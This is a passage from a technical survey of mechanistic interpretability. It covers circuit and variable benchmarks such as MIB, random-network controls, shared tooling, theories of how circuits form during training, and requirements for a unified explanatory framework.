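EAP-IG, which estimates each edge's effect from averaged gradients, performed best overall in the circuit track. Methods that select whole components did badly, probably because including a component counts all its outgoing edges toward the circuit's size. The table compares some of the edge-level methods. For the known circuit, the score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct edge ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one.

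| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, indirect objects (CMD) | Qwen-2.5, indirect objects (CMD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching every edge separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, varying the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, varying the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Patching every edge separately measures what the gradient methods only estimate. It had the best CMD on GPT-2 small but the worst score on the one model whose correct edges are known. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples because it is slow, and that the effects of single edges may not predict what happens when many are missing at once. The result is a reason to doubt that the method with the best CMD has also found the right edges, though one specially trained model is not much evidence.

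In the variable track, the score is interchange-intervention accuracy for every task except indirect objects. DAS, which learns directions for a chosen variable, usually did best. Mueller and colleagues also tried selecting from units that already existed, either SAE features or the standard dimensions of the activation vector. These are the RAVEL results for Llama, averaged over layers:

| Units | Continent | Country | Language |
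|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 53% | 47% | 47% |
| Selected SAE features | 64% | 50% | 55% |
| Selected standard dimensions | 68% | 53% | 58% |
| Directions learned by DAS | 75% | 58% | 63% |

Half the RAVEL swaps should leave the answer unchanged, so a swap that did nothing would score about 50%. Even DAS scored only modestly above that baseline on countries.

No method found the carry variable convincingly. In Gemma the results were at chance, and in Llama the best layer reached 65%. Mueller and colleagues accept that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it nonlinearly. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku don't use one, so a method that found no carry variable might be right but would still score low on the benchmark.

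### Later results

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues opened MIB to other teams and report the results in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, and one team entered two methods in the variable track.

One team did well at finding circuits by averaging the edge scores from several existing methods. Another recalculated the scores on many resamples of the training data, discarded edges that helped in some samples and hurt in others, and replaced the usual greedy selection of edges with an optimisation over the whole circuit. There was no overall winner, because the averaging team had the strongest CPR results and the resampling team had the strongest CMD results. Many entries covered only the smaller models. The resampling team's CMD on multiple choice in Llama was 0.45, worse than the 0.14 for ordinary EAP-IG, which suggests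 that its gains may not extend to every task.

On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the best averaging method had a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03. If a set of circuits has an average recovery of 2.43, its average distance from 1, which CMD measures, must be at least 1.43. The method must therefore have selected different edges for each score, so anyone using it to find a circuit has to choose a score first.

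In the variable track, adding nonlinear steps to DAS raised the average RAVEL scores in Llama to about 84% for continents, 70% for countries and 72% for languages. This large improvement is open to the objection about flexible alignment maps, as Arad and colleagues acknowledge. A simpler version, with one nonlinear function and no extra network, did about as well as the more expressive one, which is somewhat reassuring, but it did not improve on DAS for the carry.

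### Learned features against simple baselines

RAVEL, AxBench and SAEBench test narrower claims than MIB does. RAVEL also requires a method to change one attribute of a city without changing the others, which copying the whole activation vector cannot do. AxBench tests steering towards named concepts. SAEBench compares SAEs with one another and adds practical tests, such as removing gender bias, to the usual reconstruction scores. It can show which SAE is best, but not whether SAEs are better than other methods.

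In MIB, SAE features were generally no better than standard dimensions, and on RAVEL in Llama they were slightly worse. Mueller and colleagues consider this consistent with the poor results of SAEs on AxBench. They used the same supervised procedure to select from SAE features and standard dimensions, so a difference in supervision doesn't explain the result. Such a difference is a good reason not to count a loss to DAS against SAEs, because DAS is given the variable in advance, while SAEs are supposed to discover features that nobody has named.

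The standard dimensions in MIB are entries of the residual stream or of a head's output, so the result does not show that neurons beat features. Arora and colleagues argued for neurons inside the MLP blocks, which MIB did not test.

### Five criteria

No single score covers everything an explanation should do, so Barez and colleagues propose judging every method on five criteria.

| Criterion | Question | Example of a measure |
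|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do a method's importance scores match the effects of real interventions? | Correlation between the two across prompts |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | Share of prompts on which intervening has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that should not matter? | Agreement between features found with different random seeds |
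| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | The three formulas below |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Improvement in people's predictions of what the model will do |

For causal validity, they define

necessity = 1 − (score with the circuit removed) / (full score)

sufficiency = (score with only the circuit kept) / (full score)

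specificity = (effect on the target task) / (total effect on the target and control tasks),

where an effect is the size of the change in score when the circuit is removed.

In a hypothetical example, the full model scores 0.90, removing the circuit lowers the score to 0.18, and keeping only the circuit gives 0.72. Removing the circuit also changes the scores on two control tasks by 0.08 and 0.10.

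- Necessity is 1 − 0.18/0.90 = 0.80.
- Sufficiency is 0.72/0.90 = 0.80.
- The effect on the target is 0.90 − 0.18 = 0.72, so specificity is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.08 + 0.10) = 0.80.

The three scores are equal only because of the numbers chosen. Suppose the model had a backup that took over when the circuit was removed, and still scored 0.81. Sufficiency would remain 0.80, but necessity would fall to 0.10. The effect on the target would be 0.09, so specificity would fall to 0.09/0.27, or 0.33. A low necessity score could therefore reflect this kind of self-repair rather than a bad explanation.

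The formulas for necessity and sufficiency also do not correct for chance accuracy. If the task had two options and removing the circuit left the model guessing, the model would still score 0.50, and necessity would be only 0.44. The recovery formula avoids this by subtracting a baseline. Specificity depends heavily on which control tasks the researcher includes, and it is lower for parts that the model reuses across tasks. Induction heads help with both copying and identifying indirect objects, so they would score poorly if each task served as a control for the other.

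Barez and colleagues describe the framework as a starting point. They acknowledge that other formulas may suit some cases better, that any pass mark is somewhat arbitrary, and that testing all five criteria is expensive, especially the human studies.

One of their measures of stability, consistency between checkpoints, needs care with emergent capabilities. It makes sense for a model whose mechanism is no longer changing, but a correct explanation should change across a transition. A method that found the same circuit before and after a network grokked modular addition would look stable, but it would have missed the change it needed to explain.

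### Dead salmon and random baselines

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found parts of its brain that predicted the emotional content of the photographs. They had tested many brain regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to match by chance.

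*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to neural networks. In one demonstration, a probe used the activations of a BERT model with random weights to predict, with nontrivial accuracy, whether film reviews were positive or negative. The probe could do this because the activations still depended on the words in the review, even though the model had learned nothing. The paper also cites work in which SAEs, circuit searches and causal abstraction produced plausible explanations of random networks. Correcting for multiple tests is not enough to rule out such results, because an effect can be well above chance and still be no larger than in a random network.

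The remedy is a control network where the explanation should fail, like the one that exposed the weakness of the coset interventions. If the trained network scores higher than all B random networks, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 random networks are enough for a p-value of 0.048. Researchers can randomise all the weights or just one block, rotate a layer's activations, or shuffle the labels. These controls need not involve training, and several take no more compute than one run of the model.

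*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists partly trained checkpoints among the possible comparisons, and these suit emergent capabilities particularly well. If a proposed mechanism for addition scores as highly on a checkpoint that can't add as on one that can, it doesn't explain the ability. It might instead describe how the model represents numbers, which the model could have learned much earlier. Testing on a fully random network would not expose this problem, because the explanation would probably fail there simply because the network had learned nothing.

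The random circuits in MIB are a different kind of control. They come from the trained model, so beating them shows that the choice of edges matters, but not that the circuit reflects anything learned in training.

### Shared tools

Even researchers who agree on the tests often can't run them on each other's results, because each paper tends to come with its own code and file format. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library with thirteen methods for finding circuits. Each method saves its results in the same format, which records the task, model, settings and an importance score for each component. Other parts of the library can then test the circuit, or use it to prune or fine-tune the model.

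The library runs six kinds of test. Two measure how much of the behaviour the circuit recovers, under gentler and harsher ways of disabling everything else. The others check whether

- a new sample of data gives a similar circuit;
- the circuit's score holds up when the prompts are reworded or altered;
- it does better than random circuits of the same size;
- it also works on a related task.

The library can report each circuit's recovery under several kinds of ablation. Seth and colleagues stress this because earlier work found that changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods. A published claim that one method beats another may therefore hold only for the replacement values used in that comparison.

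CircuitKIT should make it easier to repeat a circuit search with several methods. But only six of its thirteen methods have been tested on several model families, and Seth and colleagues have validated the other seven only on GPT-2 and the indirect-object task. The format also covers only heads, MLP blocks and neurons, so it leaves out transcoder features and the variables of an algorithm. "Neuron" has two meanings in the library. By default it is one of the dimensions that an MLP block reads from or writes to the residual stream, and users have to change a setting to get the hidden units inside the block. Two people could therefore use the same library, method and model and report neuron circuits with no units in common.

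### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

Štefánik and colleagues argue that RAVEL, MIB and similar benchmarks are too controlled to reveal much about how the strongest models reason. In their AIMO Interpretability Challenge, named after the AI Mathematical Olympiad, entrants make predictions instead of finding circuits. They receive an olympiad-level problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem, such as different numbers. Their system has to predict whether the model will get most of the changed versions wrong.

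Mathematicians annotated the problems with symbolic solutions, so the organisers can generate new versions and check the answers automatically. The organisers planned 150 problems for training and 30 for testing. With at least eight models, that gives about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. A separate track covers models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, for teams that want to train SAEs or transcoders.

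The organisers tried two simple baselines on an 8-billion-parameter model. A probe on its activations was right 58% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned was right 69% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The margins of error were about 7 and 10 percentage points respectively, so the probe may have been only slightly better than guessing.

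This test has the advantage of correct answers, and it concerns something people want to know before they rely on a model. But the answers are about behaviour, so a team could win with a better measure of confidence without knowing how the model solves the problems. A team could also lose despite understanding the model's method for one type of problem very well. A mechanistic entry would be impressive mainly if it clearly beat entries that used confidence alone.

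### Ranking without translation

MIB includes circuits and variables for the same task in the same model. For multiple-choice questions in Llama, EAP-IG finds a circuit with a CMD of 0.14, and DAS finds a subspace for the position of the right option with an average accuracy of 77%. These scores don't measure whether the circuit's edges carry the information in that subspace, and neither track tests this directly. A direct test would disable everything outside the circuit and then swap the subspace. If the swap still moved the answer to the predicted option, the two results would be parts of one explanation.

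*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows why a common score can't do this job. It treats every explanation as a simplified model that answers questions about the network, and defines its error as

L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, explanation's answer to q),

where q ranges over the chosen questions and D measures the disagreement. Probe accuracy, circuit faithfulness and interchange-intervention accuracy all have this form, but with different questions. A circuit's question is what the model does when everything else is ablated. An algorithm's question is what happens when one variable takes its value from another input. A circuit diagram makes no prediction about that, because it has no variables to swap. Two explanations can share a score only on questions that both of them answer, and asking fewer questions makes it easier for incompatible explanations to do equally well.

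Knowing the correct circuit would help distinguish competing explanations, but few tasks have a known circuit. Researchers get known circuits by building or training networks to contain them, usually for simple tasks, and a method that works on these networks may fail on circuits that form in ordinary training. In ordinary language models, a benchmark can test whether an explanation predicts the effects of interventions, but it can't compare the explanation with a known mechanism.

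The choice of models also limits what we can learn about emergence from these benchmarks. On MIB's addition questions, GPT-2 small scores 0% and Llama 96%, which is the kind of gap an account of emergence should explain. Mueller and colleagues mostly leave out models that can't do a task, which is reasonable because there would be no successful computation to find. They also include no Pythia models, whose public checkpoints have made much of the research on training possible. A method could therefore lead both tracks without being tested on whether it can detect a partly formed mechanism.

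## Theories that derive mechanisms from training data

The benchmarks test explanations of fully trained networks. Several recent theories instead try to derive which features and circuits will form, and when, from the structure of the training data and the effect of gradient descent on the weights. A successful theory would use the same assumptions to explain what a model computes, why that computation formed, and why behaviour changed suddenly.

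### Skills learned one at a time

Michaud and colleagues proposed the quantization model in 2023. It treats a network's abilities as many separate skills, or quanta, each of which the network either has or lacks. The network tends to learn skills that help with many training examples before those that help with very few.

Suppose there are only four skills, with frequencies proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16, and each example needs exactly one of them. An example costs 1 unit of loss until the network learns its skill, and nothing afterwards. If learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, and the commonest skill takes 1,000 steps, training goes like this:

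| Skill | Share of examples | Learned at step | Average loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2% | 1,000 | 0.298 |
| 2 | 17.6% | 4,000 | 0.122 |
| 3 | 7.8% | 9,000 | 0.044 |
| 4 | 4.4% | 16,000 | 0 |

A test of the fourth skill alone would show a sudden jump at step 16,000, when the average loss falls by only 0.044. With thousands of skills, the separate drops in average loss are too small to see. If the frequency of the kth skill is proportional to 1/k^(1+α), the loss that remains after the model learns K skills is roughly proportional to 1/K^α. If the number of skills a model can learn is also proportional to its size, loss falls as a power law of model size, much as researchers observe.

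Frequency can't be the only influence on the order. A network learning to compute x⁸ might find it much easier to learn squaring first and apply it three times. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, therefore add a second factor:

learning time ∝ (difficulty, given the skills already learned) / (share of examples that need the skill).

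The derivation uses an approximation to gradient descent. Examples that need the same missing skill push the weights in the same direction, so more such examples produce a stronger push.

They tested the formula on parity tasks, where the answer depends on whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. Among 64 equally complex tasks, networks learned the more frequent ones earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. The drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the drop for a typical task.

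In an experiment that bears more directly on mechanisms, Minniti and colleagues paired "parent" tasks with "child" tasks whose answers a network could work out from the parent's answer. When child questions were 1.1 times as frequent as parent questions, networks learned the parent tasks first. When they were five times as frequent, networks learned most of the child tasks first, and the loss curves fitted a model in which networks computed the child answers directly better than one in which they went through the parent's answer. The functions were the same in both cases, so the frequencies in the data seem to have changed how the networks computed them. However, the evidence for the two routes comes from the order of learning and the loss curves, not from the networks' internals.

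The team also trained a small transformer to write numbers as English words. They recovered 13 candidate skills from the gradients at its saved checkpoints, then built a simpler model that chose the same next word as the transformer 84.7% of the time. Skills learned later tended to be rarer, as the formula implies. But the team identified the skills after training had finished rather than predicting them. They have not tried the method on natural language, and they leave open whether a second run would yield the same skills.

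A smooth loss curve is also weak evidence for separate skills. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a toy model with 1,024 features. When every feature had its own dimension, the model learned frequent features first but learned each one along a smooth exponential curve. The total loss still followed a power law in training time, with exponent (a + 2b − 1)/a, where a and b measure how quickly the features' frequency and importance fall off.

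When Chen and colleagues squeezed the same features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped, the model learned them in parallel. The exponent in the middle of training was then about 1 whatever the values of a and b, compared with 0.09 without the overlap for a = 1.1 and b = 0. Their model is far simpler than a transformer, but if language models rely on superposition, frequency may affect the order of learning less than the quantization model implies. The S-shaped loss curves of individual tokens are more direct evidence of stepwise learning than any total loss.

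### Hierarchy in the data

The quantization model starts with a list of skills and does not derive the circuits that carry them out. In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) try to derive the known phenomena of induction heads, function vectors and self-repair from the structure of the data.

Their first data set resembles a document with one subject and many short passages, each on its own topic. The program writes a sequence of 128 tokens as follows:

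1. Choose one of four subjects for the whole sequence.
2. Divide the sequence into 16 segments and choose one of 16 topics for each, with probabilities that depend on the subject.
3. Fill the first six positions of each segment with tokens typical of its topic.
4. Add a marker, then a final token that depends on both the topic and the subject.

To predict the final token well, a model must infer the topic from the current segment and the subject from all the earlier segments. The flat version has the same vocabulary and layout, but its final token depends only on the topic, so the earlier segments don't help.

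Rohweder and colleagues trained ten pairs of six-layer transformers, with one model in each pair trained on data with the hierarchy and the other on data without it. Scores for induction heads, function vectors and self-repair between heads were much higher with the hierarchy and close to zero without it. All three differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The difference in self-repair between whole layers was weaker and was not significant after the correction.

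Their explanation begins with Bayes' rule. If eᵢ(s) is the evidence that segment i provides for subject s, then

log P(s | text) = log P(s) + Σ eᵢ(s) + a constant.

Because the evidence is additive, separate heads can collect it from separate segments and add their results to the residual stream. Heads that estimate the same subject are partly redundant, which could explain self-repair.

The argument shows that a good model must combine evidence from different parts of the context, but not that it must use induction heads to do so. Mamba copies repeated sequences without any attention heads. The proof about self-repair also assumes that a head's contribution averages roughly zero, given the true subject and the other heads' contributions. But a head that estimates the subject should normally push towards the right answer, so its average contribution would not be zero.

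The team then trained two models with 17 million parameters on larger synthetic corpora. In the flat corpus, each token depended only on the few tokens before it. In the other, a grammar divided documents into sections, paragraphs and sentences, and each document had its own set of common words. The model trained on the grammar-based corpus developed induction heads at about step 6,000, and its function vectors became much more effective from about the same point. It also showed self-repair. The model trained on the flat corpus developed none of the three.

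Rohweder and colleagues also examined checkpoints of one model trained on natural text, OLMo-1B. They found induction heads and self-repair between layers, but did not look for function vectors, to save compute. They could not test whether hierarchy caused these phenomena, because OLMo-1B has no counterpart trained on text without hierarchy.

The synthetic comparison also changes both hierarchy and the usefulness of distant context. In both flat data sets, a model gains nothing by looking far back, so the results may show only that these mechanisms form when distant context is useful. Singh and colleagues found induction heads in models trained on short sequences of images and labels with no obvious hierarchy, so the paper's claim that hierarchy is absolutely necessary is too strong. Training on a flat corpus that repeats random passages would test whether useful distant context is enough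 without hierarchy.

### A rate law for missing parts

Neither theory gives a formula for the step at which a particular circuit will form. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, proposes one, modelled on nucleation, the process by which a crystal starts to form when enough molecules happen to line up. The rate at which a circuit forms is

J = N · ν · σ(c) · e^(−βK) − D.

- N is the number of places where the circuit could form, such as heads that are not yet committed to another job.
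- ν is how often training makes an attempt.
- σ(c) is the drive from the data, which is zero until the share c of relevant examples passes a threshold.
- K is the number of missing parts, and β sets the cost of each.
- D is the rate at which training destroys partly or fully formed circuits.

The central claim is that training doesn't reward a partly complete circuit, so all the missing parts have to align in one attempt. If each missing part made success ten times less likely, a circuit missing three parts would take ten times as long to form as one missing two, however many parts it already had. In small networks trained on parity tasks, Dong found that circuits with three, four and five parts took similar times to form when each was missing three, with median times differing by a factor of at most 1.37. Parity suits the theory because knowing only some of the relevant bits doesn't help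 in guessing the answer.

In another task from the same preprint, networks had to add up the K preceding tokens. When K was 3 or more, they found a shortcut that needed only two earlier tokens, so Dong withdrew the claim that these results measure the cost per part.

Dong looked for the same all-or-nothing structure in language models by removing single attention heads from Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. Tests of seven capabilities at five checkpoints gave 32 informative cases. Removing one part of a circuit left a median of 17% of the capability, whereas 50% to 83% would have remained if each part contributed its own share. Removing a random head left 100%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Dong counts a head as a part only if removing it alone destroys the capability, which made a large loss almost certain. A finished circuit can also need all its parts even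 if training improved each one gradually, as in Singh and colleagues' explanation of the sudden formation of induction heads, which multiplies three quantities together.

The forecasts cover only induction heads. In five Pythia models, the induction head formed at about 1.241 times the step at which the previous-token head formed. If the previous-token head formed at step 800, for example, the induction head should form at about step 993. Dong used this fixed ratio to predict when induction heads would form in six other Pythia models, with a median error of 5%. OLMo-1B, from a different family, had a ratio of 1.244. A simpler version, which used a single attention score at step 512, had a median error of 12.8%.

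These are good results for a rule with one constant, but five of the six test models were variants of Pythia trained on deduplicated data. Trott found that previous-token attention appears after about 1,000 steps in every Pythia size he examined, so a forecast that always gave the usual step might also do well. The warning is also short, and choosing which head to watch required already knowing the circuit. The ratio implies a β of about 0.23, so each extra part lengthens the wait by only about a quarter. Dong accepts that circuits in real models do not form by blind search.

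Experiments that change the training data are more convincing. Dong continued training Pythia-70M on plain text mixed with passages of repeated tokens. Induction heads formed in none of 12 runs where these passages made up 26% or less of the mix, but in four of five runs at 28%. If the model first trained for too long on plain text, a mix that would have worked earlier no longer did. Resetting only the query and key weights restored the ability to form induction heads in all six runs, while resetting the value and output weights restored it in none. This supports the idea that the available heads had become specialized for other attention patterns.

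The work is a preprint by one independent researcher, Dong, who made all these measurements. Dong says the result files and scripts are public, so others can check the calculations, but another team would need to run new experiments to replicate the threshold or the forecasts.

### Fillers and roles

A theory of how circuits form must also describe what they read and write. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) argues that networks represent structure by binding fillers, such as words, to roles, such as subject and object. It describes trained networks and does not cover training.

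Suppose the vector for "actor" is (1, 2) and the vector for "chef" is (3, 1). Adding them gives (4, 3) both for "the actor will see the chef" and for "the chef will see the actor". A filler-role representation multiplies each word's vector by a vector for its role before adding:

h = Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ,

where ⊗ is the outer product, which turns two vectors into a matrix. If the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1), the first sentence gives a matrix with columns (1, 2) and (3, 1), and the second gives the same columns in reverse order. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 0) recovers the subject.

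Zhang and McCoy set two standards for success. An account should be precise, with an equation that can construct a representation without running the network. It should also be explanatory, in that it accounts for the ways in which researchers can read and edit representations. From their equation they derive four existing methods:

| Method | In terms of fillers and roles |
|---|---|
| Vector analogies | The difference between two fillers in the same role |
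| Linear probes | Recovering the filler of one role |
| Sparse autoencoders | One feature for each pair of filler and role |
| Activation patching | Replacing the filler of one role |

They fitted the equation, followed by a linear map, to small recurrent networks, three embedding models and three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. The fit explained more than 90% of the variance in the embedding models and more than 60% in the language models. Probes built from the equation were about as accurate as trained probes, and patches built from it had almost exactly the same effects as ordinary patches. However, those patches started from a real activation, and the equation supplied only the change.

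The account does well by these two standards, but on very simple material. Every sentence had the form "the … will … the …", and the researchers specified the roles by hand. Ordinary text has no agreed list of roles, and the equation doesn't identify which heads or neurons bind a word to its role.

### A mechanics of learning

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, make the case for a more general theory, which they call learning mechanics. They see five signs that it is emerging:

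- idealised networks that researchers can solve exactly;
- limits, such as infinite width, that simplify the mathematics;
- simple empirical laws, such as the power laws for loss;
- theories that separate the effects of training settings such as the learning rate;
- behaviour that recurs across different networks and tasks.

Their standard for success is much broader than the two that Zhang and McCoy set. The theory should be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. It should start from the equations of training, make numerical predictions that experiments confirm, and state where it stops working. It should also reduce the trial and error in choosing training settings, help people design data sets, and give work on AI safety a firmer foundation.

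A theory could meet most of these standards without identifying any circuits. Simon and colleagues mainly want to predict aggregate quantities. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and they expect the theory to break down in many small or handcrafted cases. The network that adds modulo 113 may be one such case, although its mechanism is among the best understood in the field.

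### Predicting a mechanism before anyone finds it

None of these theories has yet predicted a particular mechanism in a large model before researchers found it. Dong's forecasts come closest, but they predict when a circuit described years earlier will form, in models of about a billion parameters or fewer. Like the forecasts from fine-tuning, they concern when an ability appears, not how it works. Rohweder and colleagues also chose phenomena already known. To predict an unknown mechanism from the data, a theory would need a list of the computations that lower a model's loss on that data, and nobody has such a list for natural text.

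Two-step factual recall allows a more modest test. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to get from Dallas to Austin both through Texas and by a direct shortcut. If the parent-and-child result carries over to language models, the shortcut should be stronger for cities that the training text mentions more often with their state capital. Researchers could count these mentions for a model with public training data, such as OLMo, and publish a ranking of cities by predicted shortcut strength before examining the model. They could then replace the model's representation of the state, as in the swap from Texas to California, and see for which cities the answer changes to the new state's capital.

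## What a unified framework would need to provide

Causal abstraction, shared benchmarks and theories of training deal with different parts of the problem, so comparing them requires a list of what a complete framework should do. Researchers have published several partial lists. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah describes the aim as reverse engineering. He compares a network's parameters to a compiled program and its architecture to the machine that runs it. On this view, a good explanation would resemble the program's source code.

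*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets conditions for a mechanistic explanation. It should be about the network itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, trace causes step by step, and be falsifiable. It should also be more concise than the behaviour it explains. Conciseness alone isn't enough, because a zip file is concise but doesn't help anyone understand its contents.

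Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require explanatory faithfulness, meaning that the explanation's intermediate steps must match the network's activations layer by layer. For example, if a network adds three numbers, an explanation that gets the order of the additions wrong would still predict every output, but it would fail this test. They think that each network has a single ideal explanation for researchers to aim at. This is hard to reconcile with the XOR network, where two different algorithms passed every intervention.

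### Seven requirements

These conditions, the five evaluation criteria from Barez and colleagues, and the disagreements over particular tasks suggest seven requirements.

| Requirement | What passing would look like |
|---|---|
| Translation between units | From an explanation in learned features, researchers correctly predict what changing particular neurons will do, and the reverse |
| A rule for when two circuits are the same mechanism | The rule correctly sorts networks whose algorithms are known, and separate teams that apply it agree |
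| An account of what is left unexplained | Researchers publish the size of the gap and a list of inputs where the explanation should fail, and it fails there |
| A link from training to mechanism to behaviour | Before changing the training data, researchers predict which mechanism will form, when, and what the model will then do |
| Prediction on new inputs and later checkpoints | Forecasts based on the explanation beat forecasts based on behaviour alone |
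| Transfer across architectures | Researchers use an explanation of a transformer to predict the effects of interventions in a different kind of network |
| Affordable cost at large scale | One team can explain a capability in a frontier model, and another can check it, for a small fraction of the cost of training |

Translating between units is difficult partly because each unit leaves researchers with different work to do. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers who present a circuit of transcoder features also have to show that the transcoder is faithful to the model, while those who present a circuit of heads and MLP blocks have to work out what each one does. A translation also has to limit which maps it allows. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (2025), a philosophical paper on computational explanation, warns that looser mapping rules may admit too many claims about what a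 system represents. Parasite features are an example of this problem.

A rule for when two mechanisms count as the same has to specify a level of description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three levels that David Marr proposed for any machine that processes information: the goal of the computation, the algorithm and representations that achieve it, and the physical implementation. The goal of the computation is the same in clock and pizza networks, but the algorithms differ. The rule would also have to settle borderline cases, such as two clock networks that use different frequencies.

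#### Measuring the gap

A circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variance in a behaviour, according to Barez and colleagues. How serious the remainder looks depends on the scale. One common measure for learned features is

loss recovery = (reconstructed loss − ablated loss) / (original loss − ablated loss).

Suppose a model's loss is 2.0. It rises to 2.3 when reconstructed activations replace the real ones, and to 10 when researchers ablate the activations. Loss recovery is 7.7/8, or 96%. Now suppose that 1.7 of the loss is unavoidable, and that halving the rest takes a hundred times as much training compute. The reconstruction has doubled the avoidable part from 0.3 to 0.6, which is equivalent to losing 99% of the compute. (These numbers are invented.)

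Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, made this objection to the best SAEs of the time. He estimated that inserting an SAE at a single layer usually reduced a model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Neel Nanda replied that finding the right scaling curve is hard, so the conversion to compute is uncertain. Neither measure shows which inputs the explanation gets wrong. The circuits for indirect objects had good average scores but still missed most of the model's mistakes, so the requirement includes a list of expected failures.

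#### From training to behaviour

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. The code is much easier to understand, but it can't explain a particular capability on its own, because the same code can produce different mechanisms when the training data changes.

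Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, show how much is missing. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu et al., 2026) surveys a dispute over whether this creates new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. In one line of work, the original model matches the trained one when given enough attempts at each problem. For example, if the original model solves a problem 2% of the time, its chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Raising its success rate to 60% would look like a new ability if the models were scored on one attempt, but not if they were scored on 100.

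The internal evidence is also mixed. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that directions for backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, already exist before reasoning training. They also cite a circuit analysis in which fine-tuning on worked solutions produced a set of new attention heads, while reinforcement learning activated far fewer. In other studies, models trained with reinforcement learning produced solutions that the original model never did. These findings may be compatible if, as work on synthetic tasks suggests, reinforcement learning can combine skills into new abilities only when earlier training has taught the separate skills.

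This is the question Snell and colleagues left open about fine-tuning, but at a larger scale. Hu and colleagues list a unified theoretical framework among the field's needs. To answer this question, such a framework would have to predict from the training data which skills a model will be able to combine, and identify the parts of the model that combine them.

#### Transfer and cost

Researchers found the induction mechanism in Mamba through a new search, so its resemblance to the transformer mechanism does not count as a successful prediction. A fairer test of whether an explanation transfers to a new architecture would be to publish the expected effects of an intervention before examining that architecture.

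Barez and colleagues describe detailed analysis of the largest models as expensive and sometimes intractable. AI systems can describe features in bulk, but they can repeat the same error in every description, so people still have to check. Barez and colleagues suggest that experts review a random sample, perhaps 5%. Reviewing 5% of a million features at five minutes each would take more than 4,000 hours, and it would check only the descriptions of individual features, not how the features work together.

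### Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs

Researchers usually test an explanation by intervening on the model, and rarely by predicting the model's answers to unfamiliar inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tests such predictions on 270 small transformers trained to judge whether strings of brackets are valid.

Two rules gave the right answer for every training string. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point along the way. The string "())(" separates the rules:

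| Position | Bracket | Opening so far | Closing so far | Breaks the nesting rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | 0 | No |
| 2 | ) | 1 | 1 | No |
| 3 | ) | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 4 | ( | 2 | 2 | No |

The counts are equal at the end, so the counting rule accepts the string, but the nesting rule rejects it because of position 3. The training data contained no strings like this. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar kinds of string. On 1,000 strings on which the rules disagree, some models followed the counting rule, others the nesting rule, and a few used only the first bracket.

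Li and colleagues then used only familiar strings to look for signs of which rule each model had learned. In some models, a head's attention from the end of the string separated the positions that broke the nesting rule from the rest. Models with such a head were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the new strings. This attention pattern still helped predict which rule a model would apply after the team accounted for settings such as depth and weight decay. No one-layer model had such a head or learned the nesting rule.

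The team tested whether these heads carried out the rule by forcing all heads to spread their attention evenly. Accuracy under the nesting rule fell in models whose heads attended to the violations in the new strings, but rose in models with the more common type of head, which attended to the other positions. The common type therefore interfered with the rule, even though its presence was a sign that a model had learned nesting.

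Ablation on familiar strings would have revealed little of this, because it lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average and its effects on familiar and new strings were weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate on familiar strings but fail on new ones. If so, an ablation that changes nothing on ordinary inputs is weak evidence that a component doesn't matter.

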